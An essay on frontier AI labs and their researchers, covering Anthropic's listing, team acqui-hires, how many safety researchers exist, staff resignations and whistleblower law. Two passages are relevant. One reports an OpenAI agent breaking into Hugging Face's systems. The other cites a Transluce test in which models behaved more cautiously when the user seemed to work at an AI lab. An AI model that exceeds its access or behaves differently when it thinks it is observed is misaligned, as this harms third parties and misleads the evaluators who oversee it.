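*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compares American companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003 and completed the listing with companies that filed and then withdrew. Companies that withdraw may be weaker to begin with. To account for this, Bernstein uses movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing. A falling market makes a company more likely to withdraw, whatever the quality of its research, so which companies went public depended partly on luck.

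Companies that went public produced about as many patents as they would have if they had stayed private, but other inventors cited the new patents about 40% less. Many of the companies' skilled inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The companies also hired new inventors and bought more patents and businesses.

Some employees may have left because they could sell their stock, and others because of pressure from shareholders. Bernstein found that research quality fell less when the chief executive also chaired the board and so had more protection from shareholders. Anthropic's founders have much stronger protection. They hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses most of the board. If shareholder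 pressure was the main cause of the departures, Anthropic should lose fewer people than the companies in the study did, but this protection would not keep an engineer who has $30 million and wants to stop working.

The listing could reduce concentration by giving some researchers enough money to fund a start-up themselves, or to work at a university or charity without anyone replacing their unvested stock. It could also increase concentration by giving Anthropic about $118 billion, before fees, to spend on computing power and staff. The $25 million needed to replace Ines's stock would be about 0.02% of that. Bernstein found that newly public companies buy more innovation from outside, which suggests that Anthropic might rehire some of the researchers who leave or buy their start-ups. The same would apply to OpenAI if it listed in 2027.

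### Why pay may follow computing power

A researcher can add more value where she has more to work with. Goodwin's *Why the AI Race Hinges on Elite Talent* (2025) makes the complementary point that companies also need skilled researchers to use their computing power efficiently. A simple model shows what this implies for concentration. Suppose the yearly value of a company's research, in millions of dollars, is

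V = √(C × N),

where C is its yearly spending on computing in millions of dollars and N is its number of researchers. Doubling both doubles the value, but doubling only one raises it by 41%. One more researcher adds about ½√(C/N), so her contribution depends on how much computing power there is per researcher.

Suppose one lab spends $9 billion on computing, a group of start-ups spends $1 billion between them, and there are 1,000 researchers in total. If each side has 500, another researcher is worth about $2.1 million a year to the lab and $700,000 to the start-ups. The lab can outbid the start-ups until it has 900 researchers and they have 100. Another researcher is then worth about $1.6 million a year to either side, and the lab's share of researchers equals its share of computing power.

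In this model, a shorter non-compete would make researchers move sooner but would not change how they end up divided among the companies. Doubling the start-ups' computing budget would raise their share of researchers from 10% to 18%. The formula is only an illustration, because some good research needs few chips and a lab may not be able to coordinate 900 people as well as the square root implies. Still, it suggests that a government that wants more researchers outside the largest labs might achieve more by paying for computing power than by changing employment law.

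Zuckerberg used similar reasoning to defend Meta's offers in July 2025, when he told The Information that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing should compete as hard as it could for the 50 to 70 best researchers. If 60 researchers cost $50 million a year each, that would total $3 billion, or about 4% of the $72 billion that Meta spent on data centres and other capital investment in 2025. They would pay for themselves if they made that investment 5% more productive. Zuckerberg also said that recruits asked for as many chips and as few subordinates as possible, so computing power was part of the offer as well as a reason for the high pay.

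### Mission, freedom and status

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in July 2025 that many of his staff had turned down offers from Meta, a richer company, and that Anthropic would not raise individual salaries to match them. This is evidence that mission or loyalty matters as well as money, but staying was not much of a financial sacrifice. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and its value had risen about 24-fold by the time it went public, although new shares diluted each holding. The employees could not have known how well the stock would do, but many of them probably expected it to rise.

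Amodei has apparently become less confident about why people join. A source told Axios that he was worried about recruits who came for the money rather than the mission. Anthropic now asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, Fore reported. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had admitted being unhappy with the idea. The question is a weak filter because candidates who want the stock can easily give the answer the company wants.

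Offering lower pay would be a stronger test, since people who cared mainly about money would go elsewhere. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared the job offers that individual biologists had received at the same time. Offers that let them publish and pursue their own research paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less, and some of the biologists were willing to accept the lower pay.

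Freedom seems to have mattered at DeepMind too. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind also tightened its rules on publication, as described earlier. By Stern's reasoning, such changes make a job less valuable to a scientist who values publishing, even if her salary stays the same. But the staff who spoke to Nolan also mentioned low morale, rivals' cash offers and stock in companies about to go public, so it is unclear from their accounts how much each reason mattered.

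Researchers told Axios that they wanted influence over what a company builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Anthropic's registration statement describes a class of stock for non-founder employees that carries votes on a few matters but no right to money. These votes are too limited to give staff control, but they may appeal to people who want some say in the company's direction.

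Motives other than pay can either concentrate researchers or spread them out. Researchers who want to work on the most capable models have to join one of the companies that build them, and the status of working there also attracts people. The wish to publish or to choose one's own problems draws researchers towards universities and some start-ups.

### Hiring a whole team

A large company sometimes hires a start-up's leaders and many of its researchers at once and pays to license its technology, without buying the start-up. Goodwin describes acquiring teams from start-ups as one way large technology companies build research capacity. The company gets people who already work well together, and the licence payment gives the start-up's investors a reason to let them go.

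| Deal | Reported payment | Who moved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan and most of about 70 staff | A smaller company with a new chief executive, selling to businesses |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, co-founder Daniel De Freitas and about 30 of 130 staff | About 100 staff and the chatbot service |
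| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for a 49% stake | Chief executive Alexandr Wang and a small group | Most of the company, which cut about 200 jobs a month later |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Co-founders Varun Mohan and Douglas Chen and about 40 researchers and engineers | About 250 staff, whose company Cognition bought three days later |

The Inflection deal resembled the sale of a baseball player's contract, in that Microsoft paid the company whose employees it hired. According to The Information, Microsoft paid about $620 million for the licence and $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection's investors got their money back with a modest profit. Inflection stopped building leading models for consumers and began selling AI services to other companies.

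Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI bought out the investors and paid staff for their vested shares. Shazeer, one of the main people in the deal, left Google for OpenAI less than two years later, and OpenAI did not have to buy a company to hire him. He had already earned the payment for his existing shares, so only new stock that vested over time gave him a financial reason to stay. Google's accelerated vesting probably weakened that incentive.

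Scale AI supplied and labelled data for AI developers, and Meta wanted Wang to lead its new unit. Meta bought non-voting shares, and Scale paid the proceeds to its shareholders, including staff with vested stock, who also kept their shares. But the deal damaged the business they still owned. Google and OpenAI, both customers, cut back their work with Scale once Meta, a competitor, owned almost half of it. In July Scale dismissed about 14% of its staff.

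Windsurf is the clearest example of how a whole-team hire can divide a company. The start-up, which made an AI coding tool, was about to sell itself to OpenAI for about $3 billion. When that deal collapsed, Google paid $2.4 billion in a deal that included hiring the founders and selected employees. TechCrunch reported that about half the money went to investors and half to the people who moved. For a group of 40, that would average $30 million each, though the founders probably received much more than the others. Many of the remaining employees at first expected to receive little or nothing.

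Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, then bought the rest of Windsurf. It promised every remaining employee a share of the proceeds, waived the vesting cliff and vested their stock for the time they had already worked. Three weeks later it dismissed 30 of them and offered nine months' pay to the other 200 or so if they left. The staff left behind did better than they had feared, but that depended on a second buyer that had no obligation to be generous.

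The risk of being left with nothing after a whole-team hire makes it harder for start-ups to recruit. Suppose an engineer is offered 0.5% of a start-up that has a 30% chance of a $2.4 billion sale and is otherwise worthless. Her stake would be worth $12 million in a sale, so its expected value is $3.6 million. If half of those sales become whole-team hires that leave her with nothing, the expected value falls to $1.8 million. The start-up would need to offer her twice as much stock to compete with the same offer from a frontier lab. Founders may find it easier to raise money, however, because investors know that a large company might pay for the team even if the product fails. According to Goodwin, investors have begun to change their contracts to protect themselves against sudden departures. Similar terms could protect ordinary employees, for example by making their stock vest if the founders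 leave together.

### How merger authorities responded

In the United States, companies must notify the authorities before a large purchase of voting shares or assets and then wait, usually for 30 days. This rule does not cover hiring, purchases of non-voting shares or, in general, licences that the seller can also grant to others. The authorities can still investigate afterwards. The FTC asked Microsoft for information about Inflection, and the Justice Department reportedly looked into whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid review. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would examine whether companies were using such deals to avoid the rules. No authority is known to have undone any of the four deals.

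Britain's Competition and Markets Authority went furthest in treating a whole-team hire as a merger. In September 2024 it decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection fell under merger law because Inflection's team and know-how together amounted to enough of a business. It then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few British users and was not a strong competitor. Germany's competition authority also regarded the deal as a merger, but found that it could not intervene because Inflection did too little business in Germany. Seven European Union countries had asked the European Commission to review the deal, but withdrew their requests after a court ruling in an unrelated case limited the Commission's power to accept them.

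These reviews focused on competition between products. The sale of a start-up with 30 excellent researchers and hardly any customers could easily pass such a review, even if it left one fewer independent employer for frontier researchers. The 2023 US merger guidelines also cover competition for workers, but a company could argue that several other labs are still bidding for the same people and cite the researchers' rising pay as evidence.

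Blocking a deal might not keep the team at the start-up either. In California the whole team could resign and join the large company the next day, leaving investors and the remaining staff with nothing. Stricter review would have more effect where the buyer needs the start-up's technology as well as its people, or where enforceable non-competes give the start-up something to sell. Elsewhere, a rule giving ordinary staff a share of any large licence payment would at least make working at a start-up less risky.

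## Why safety researchers work at the same companies

Safety researchers have a wider choice of employers than capabilities researchers do. Charities, universities and government institutes hire people to test AI models and study how they fail, but hardly any of them train frontier models. Safety researchers should therefore be less concentrated in the frontier labs, and the available counts suggest that they are, though the size of the difference depends on what counts as safety work.

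### How many there are

The narrowest count covers full-time staff at organisations and teams dedicated to technical AI safety, based on websites, LinkedIn profiles and published research. It found about 610 people worldwide in September 2025, roughly twice as many as in 2022. Around 500 more worked on AI policy, governance and advocacy.

| Employer | Technical safety staff, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
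| Non-profits and start-ups | about 340 | 56% |
| Universities | about 130 | 21% |
| Frontier labs | about 90 | 15% |
| Government bodies | about 50 | 8% |

On this count the UK AI Security Institute employed about 50 technical safety researchers, more than Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30) or OpenAI (15). These figures involve guesswork. They leave out many Chinese institutes and academics who study safety alongside other subjects, and they probably undercount safety researchers at the labs, because outsiders cannot easily tell who works on what there.

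Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted safety staff more loosely and got a much higher figure for the labs. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarizes her column, she found about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat points out that the column does not define a safety role, so the total may include people who write policy or deal with abusive users. The 11,000 employees include sales and office staff, so if all 373 are researchers, they make up more than 3.4% of the labs' researchers.

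OpenAI therefore has 15 safety researchers by a narrow count or about 200 by a broad one. Replacing the narrow figures for the same companies with Olson's total raises the labs' share of the field from 15% to 42%. The 42% figure is probably too high, because it combines a broad count of lab staff with a narrow count of everyone else.

Counting publications avoids relying on job titles. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as safety or other research based on their titles. But companies choose what to publish, and a title may not reveal a paper's purpose.

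### Where new safety researchers go

MATS, a 12-week research programme in Berkeley and London, is one of the main routes into AI safety research. It had supported more than 450 researchers when *Apply to MATS 9.0* was published, which reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. More than 200 work at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and METR. That figure combines labs with non-profits and government, so it doesn't show how many graduates the labs hired.

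In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Chris Clay examined more than 600 profiles of alumni of nine training programmes. About 80% still worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Clay regards these results as a rough guide. The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and several of the programmes prepare people for policy work or journalism, where non-profits are more natural employers.

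In 2024, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* listed three graduates who described their work as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. One of the two described the job as "alignment and pretraining", so even the person doing the work may not be able to put it in one category.

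### Causes that governments can change

Access to unreleased models is the clearest reason for a safety researcher to join a lab, but researchers can get that access without being employees. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily, so outside researchers' access would be more secure if the law required it.

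Computing power also draws safety researchers to labs, though less strongly than it draws capabilities researchers, because much safety work uses finished models or small ones. Governments can fund more of this work outside the labs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) reports that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million in October 2026 to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit he founded that aims to build AI that is safe by design. OpenAI spent about 25 times as much on research computing in 2024 alone.

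Visa rules probably do little to explain why safety researchers cluster at the same companies. The rules make it harder for safety start-ups to hire, but they favour universities and many non-profits as well as large labs, because those universities and non-profits are exempt from the H-1B cap.

### Pay and mission

In Scott Stern's 2004 study of biologists, job offers that gave them more freedom paid up to a quarter less. If safety researchers behave like those biologists, a non-profit can pay them somewhat less than a lab and still recruit them.

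The pay gap in AI is often far larger than that. Suppose a lab offers a safety researcher $1 million a year in cash and stock, and a non-profit offers her $250,000. A discount of a quarter would reduce the lab's offer to $750,000, still three times the non-profit's. She would choose the non-profit only if she valued its work much more than Stern's biologists valued their freedom, or if she already had enough money.

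A safety researcher may not have to choose between money and mission, since a lab can offer both. One way to test whether safety researchers accept lower pay for the mission would be to compare offers to the same person for safety and capabilities jobs at one lab. If they do, the safety offers should be lower. No published study makes this comparison.

Some evidence suggests that newcomers care about more than money. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* reports that 30% of alumni in a MATS survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. But fewer than half of alumni responded, and giving up 12 weeks' pay early in a career is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up years of a lab salary.

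Joe Benton gave up more when he left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, less than three months before the company's shares began trading. Benton (2026) explains in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he was going to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI companies' systems. He would normally have lost any unvested stock, but he doesn't say how much. Governments could narrow the pay gap by funding non-profits or raising pay at their own testing bodies, but the labs can raise their offers in response.

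### Causes that governments cannot easily change

A safety researcher at a lab can change a product directly. If she finds a way to make a chatbot less likely to encourage self-harm, her employer can build it into a model that hundreds of millions of people use. At a non-profit, she would first have to persuade a lab to adopt it. Some safety work also makes sense only at a company with such a product. For example, engineers need the company's own systems to check that a change that reduces harmful answers doesn't make the model worse at coding or at getting facts right. Labs often give these jobs to engineers they already employ, so being able to work on the product may matter more for keeping safety staff than for attracting graduates.

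Colleagues also matter, particularly to researchers starting out. Hiring managers report a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others, so small organisations tend to hire people who can already work alone. A large lab team may have more room for a beginner. Each senior researcher who joins a lab makes it a better place to learn and leaves fewer supervisors elsewhere. Governments can pay for new posts outside the labs, but they cannot quickly produce researchers with ten years' experience to fill them.

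### Professors who move to companies

Losing professors is especially harmful because supervisors are scarce. Besides the moves to Meta described above, Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic in July 2026, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on academic leave in March, according to Zhang (张). Two of Meta's recruits, Sanmi Koyejo and Bo Li, are known for research on trustworthy AI, so these moves took senior people from safety research as well as from other areas of computer science.

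Young researchers with highly cited papers are the most likely to leave universities for industry. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites a model, based on nearly seven million papers, that compared two extremes. It estimated that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Universities lose the most when researchers leave early, because they also lose the students those researchers would have trained. A professor who always has five doctoral students, each taking five years, trains about one new researcher a year. If she leaves 25 years before retirement and the university cannot replace her, it trains about 25 fewer researchers.

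When a professor leaves, her students also lose her projects. Before Koyejo left Stanford, one of his doctoral students developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model that other researchers can download and study. Jain worked on training methods for small open models. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, told The Information that the departures would weaken Western open-source AI. Safety researchers outside the labs depend on open models because they can examine the models' inner workings without a company's permission.

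Some movement into industry could improve teaching if professors came back. Joey Gonzalez of Berkeley described a cycle in which academics learn from industry and bring that knowledge to their students. He doubts it will continue, because it is hard to give up a company's resources for a university lab with very little equipment. Companies do some training, such as Anthropic's fellowship for new safety researchers, but they have less reason than universities to train people to criticise their products.

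Schneier and Sanders advise universities to raise pay for doctoral students and junior researchers rather than compete for stars on salary, and to reward academics who advise governments or maintain public software. That might keep more people in academia early in their careers, but it would not give them the computing power that, according to Zhang, has drawn researchers away for about 15 years.

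### Whether to work inside a frontier lab

On 8 October 2026, Bengio urged researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argued that no company or country is prepared to build AI safely, and that the companies' safety work is not doing enough to slow a dangerous race because it can conflict with the goal of shipping the next model. He rejected the argument that American companies must keep going to stay ahead of China, and each company's claim that only it would use the technology responsibly. He invited researchers to join LawZero and similar groups, which gives him an interest in the outcome, though he has also spent years warning about the risks.

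The best reason for staying, which Bengio concedes, is that employees have far more information and resources than the public. They also have some influence on company policy. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies. When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a warning about the dangers of AI, important staff who stayed publicly agreed that the companies might be heading for catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

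Safety researchers' influence at a company depends partly on how easily they can leave. A company has more reason to listen to a researcher whom two rivals want to hire than to a junior colleague whose visa depends on her job, or to one in London who would have to wait a year before joining a competitor. Rules that make it easier to change jobs can therefore give more influence to safety researchers who stay.

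Employees can also lose their independence. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, and they said the dismissals could discourage others from raising concerns and working with outside experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). Even a researcher who doesn't fear dismissal loses money if she owns her employer's stock and her findings delay a product.

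Critics of working at a lab also argue that safety staff lend it credibility. A respected safety team may help a company reassure regulators and recruit people who would otherwise stay away. This is hard to test, because the team may also make the company's models safer.

Safety work can also speed up capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, began partly as safety research and helped turn language models into popular products. One participant in the discussion of *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* points out that safety researchers still disagree about whether the method has done more good than harm. Research on how to catch a model cheating is less likely to speed up capabilities than research on making it follow instructions better.

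Some people join a lab hoping that its example will improve the whole industry. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, doubts that this works when rival labs do not trust or talk to one another, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*. If Zarkesh is right, a safety researcher's influence may stop at her own company, and she would have reason to compare it with what she could achieve elsewhere.

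### Whether somebody else would do the job

Benton writes that many safety researchers at the labs feel trapped because they expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop. They assume both that the company would fill their jobs and that their replacements would be worse.

A researcher who believes someone else would take a lab job if she declined it has less reason to join, unless that person would do the job much worse. For example, if her work at the lab would be worth 10 points to the public and the next candidate's would be worth 8, she adds only 2 by joining. Her work at an independent evaluator might be worth 6 points, but if the next candidate there would contribute only 3, she adds 3 by going there instead. If the lab would otherwise leave its job empty, she adds the full 10 by joining.

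A lab that loses its first choice for a junior safety post will probably do about as well with its second. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish safety research programmes in 2026, several times the number of technical safety staff counted in 2025. It is also hard to predict who will do best. When a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior ones, the typical rating moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and one of the two strongest performers had first been rated below average.

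Senior researchers are harder to replace, but they are also scarce outside the labs. One who moves to a university or non-profit can supervise people who would otherwise have no one to learn from. Her replacement at the lab will probably come from another safety job, which then needs filling.

Few organisations collect the evidence needed to tell whether an employer could have hired someone equally good in a safety researcher's place. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* audited 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Even that comparison would not answer the question, because employers would have to report whom else they considered and how those people later performed. The comparison would also need to cover more than skill, since a replacement might be just as able but less willing to object to a dangerous release.

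The replacement argument is weaker against Bengio's appeal than against a single resignation, because he is asking many people to leave. A lab with 40 safety researchers could probably replace two within months, but if 30 left together, it would have to compete with every other employer for the few experienced people. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) argues that few organisations beyond the frontier labs and some academic groups can do difficult safety work quickly, and tests whether IT consulting firms could supply more people. If they could, labs would recover faster from a mass departure, but non-profits and governments would also find it easier to build their own teams.

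## What clustering means for oversight

If safety researchers left a frontier lab together, as Bengio has urged, the lab would lose some of the people best placed to object to a dangerous release, but outside bodies might gain people who know how a lab works. Which effect matters more depends on who can hold a lab to account. Oversight here means that people who do not answer to a company can find out what it is doing and change it. A company's own safety team does not provide oversight in this sense, though it may be an overseer's best source of information.

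### The argument that clustering weakens oversight

The argument is that overseers need scarce expertise, most of that expertise is inside the companies, and the people who have it own company stock and want careers in the industry, so outsiders depend on the companies' own account of what they do.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* also describes a test by the non-profit Transluce that shows why auditors need experience. Models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average, but a tester who didn't know about them could mistake a model's behaviour in a test for its behaviour with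 the public.

However, much of oversight doesn't require expertise in frontier AI research. A lawyer can check whether a company followed its own release procedure, and a security firm can try to break into the servers that hold its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists law firms, accountants and security testers among the possible auditors. Research expertise matters most for judging whether the company tested the right things.

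The second premise is true of people who have trained frontier models, since few organisations outside the labs can afford to train one. It is weaker for safety researchers. By the counts described earlier, the labs employ between 15% and 42% of them, so most work elsewhere. But outsiders often lack recent experience of how a lab trains its models.

Anthropic's stock awards averaged tens of millions of dollars per employee when it went public. An employee with $10 million of stock would lose $1 million if her public warning cut the share price by 10%, and she might also worry about whether another lab would hire her. Yet wealth can also make people more independent, because someone who has already sold $10 million of stock doesn't need the job. Shareholders also lose money if a disaster ruins the company, but the public bears the rest of the loss.

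The former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage told Fortune (2026) that nobody forces the labs to work with outside experts and that they "kind of write their own rules". Outsiders have some evidence that doesn't depend on the companies' own account. They can test released models, and they can learn from incidents that have a victim outside the lab, as when an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but evidence of that kind arrives after the harm.

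Even if all four premises hold, spreading researchers across more companies would not necessarily improve oversight, because oversight depends on how many experts work outside AI companies altogether. Suppose five labs employ 900 of a field's 1,000 researchers, and universities, charities and governments employ the other 100. If 400 researchers left the labs for 40 start-ups, the field would be much less concentrated, but the overseers would still have 100 researchers. Moving only 50 from the labs to public institutes would hardly change concentration, but it would give the overseers 150.

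### Why a few large labs may be easier to oversee

A regulator with 50 technical staff can assign ten of them to each of five labs, but only one to each of 50. With only five labs to oversee, it can also get to know each one's managers, procedures and past mistakes.

Clustering can help inside a company too, because several experts who share a concern are harder to ignore than one. OpenAI delayed releasing its model GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). A start-up with one part-time safety researcher might not have run the tests that raised such concerns.

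This kind of influence is not oversight, though, because the company can overrule its experts and outsiders may never learn that they objected. When there are few labs, each also has more power over a regulator that relies on voluntary access. If one lab in five withdraws, the regulator loses access to a fifth of the industry, perhaps including the most capable model.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and pressing for change, which he called voice. The option to leave usually strengthens voice because managers listen to people they could lose. But exit can also weaken voice by removing the people who would have complained most. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, whose most dissatisfied customers switched to lorries. The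 railway could rely on public money, so losing these customers did not force it to improve, and it no longer heard their complaints.

A simple calculation shows when a threat to leave works. Suppose ten safety researchers want their lab to delay a release, which would cost it $50 million. Each departure would cost the lab $20 million, and managers think each researcher has a 40% chance of leaving if they go ahead. The expected cost of ignoring them is

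10 × 0.4 × $20 million = $80 million,

so the lab delays. If unvested stock or a visa reduces the chance of leaving to 20%, the expected cost falls to $40 million and the lab goes ahead. It would also go ahead if only one of the ten worked there, since the expected cost would then be $8 million. Clustering and freedom to move both strengthen the threat.

Carrying out a threat to resign can weaken opposition within the company. Suppose 12 members of a 20-person safety team oppose a release and the other eight support it. If five of the 12 resign and the company does not replace them, only seven of the remaining 15 are opposed, and managers can truthfully say that most of the team supports the release.

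Staff can also weaken a check on their company by threatening to leave. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, which had the legal power to put the mission ahead of profit, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors left. Employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because the crisis had put at risk a deal in which they were waiting to sell stock.

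### OpenAI's exit terms and its lost safety team

OpenAI's exit agreement went much further than ordinary vesting. In May 2024, Vox reported that it barred departing staff from ever criticising the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested stock, so a former employee with $3 million of it would risk that sum by criticising the company. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee's silence meant approval.

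Speaking up worked in this case, but only after a journalist had made the terms public. The company withdrew them within a week of the report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that executives answered employees' questions about the terms at a meeting on Wednesday 22 May. The next day OpenAI confirmed that it would remove the wording and release most former staff from it, except where both sides had promised not to disparage each other. It said it had never cancelled anyone's vested stock and never would. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the distress the terms had caused.

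Altman said he had not known about the threat to employees' stock. Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox suggested he and other executives had signed papers containing it. Twelve former employees later asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as Fortune (2025) reported, and one of them disputed Altman's account in a declaration. They could speak more freely partly because the company had dropped the terms.

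In the same month, OpenAI lost the leaders of its Superalignment team, which it had set up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled for computing power. Five people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the shortage had worsened after the board crisis, in which Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman.

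OpenAI dissolved its long-term safety team and said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). At least eight more researchers had left by late August, including another co-founder, John Schulman, Fortune (2024) reported. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic, another frontier lab, so their departures left fewer critics inside OpenAI without giving any outside overseer more staff.

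The case fits Hirschman's railway example fairly well. OpenAI could do without the team because its products did not depend on the team's research. But the resignations gave outsiders evidence that OpenAI had not kept a public promise of computing power, and they could not have obtained that evidence by testing a model.

### Two resignations in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He said that colleagues who saw the danger carried on because they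 expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

The best-known reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Speaking for himself and not the company, Hubinger agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Research leaders rarely say such things while in the job, and a colleague's resignation had prompted Hubinger to do so. Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and for outside evaluators inside the labs. The timing alone does not show that Coxon influenced him.

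OpenAI lost a different kind of expertise when David Robinson left. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Outsiders get much of what they know about the company's tests from those reports. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, Robinson called OpenAI's culture broken and argued for the rigour of a nuclear plant. He wrote that fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

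OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra somewhat supports this claim, since the company gave up an early release. But Robinson complained about habits and pace, and a single delay is weak evidence about either. His essay gives readers a reason to treat the next safety report more cautiously, though he will no longer be at OpenAI to argue over its wording.

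Robinson also wrote that three and a half years had made him one of the company's longest-serving employees. Short tenures make it harder for employees to raise concerns, because people who have seen several launches are better at noticing when standards slip.

### What whistleblower law protects

Coxon and Robinson spoke publicly, and whistleblower laws protect public disclosures least. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it.

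If an employee sues, she has to show that her report contributed to her punishment. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report. This helps her because the company holds most of the records.

The law probably covered Robinson's job but probably not Coxon's, since pretraining researchers build models and do not usually manage safety risks. It also leaves out contractors. To be covered, an employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A general concern that the company is moving too fast would be unlikely to qualify.

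SB 53 does not protect people who take their concerns to journalists or outside researchers. Bot Mutiny notes that the three people OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had allegedly mishandled sensitive information. A researcher who asks an independent expert to check a worrying result therefore takes a risk she would avoid by sending the result to the attorney general, whose office may be less able to understand it.

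The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. People can report inside the company or to an authority, and can go public if the authority fails to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, and the directive may offer little protection to a researcher whose contract and workplace are in California. DeepMind's London staff depend on a 1998 British law, which covers dangers to health and safety as well as illegal conduct.

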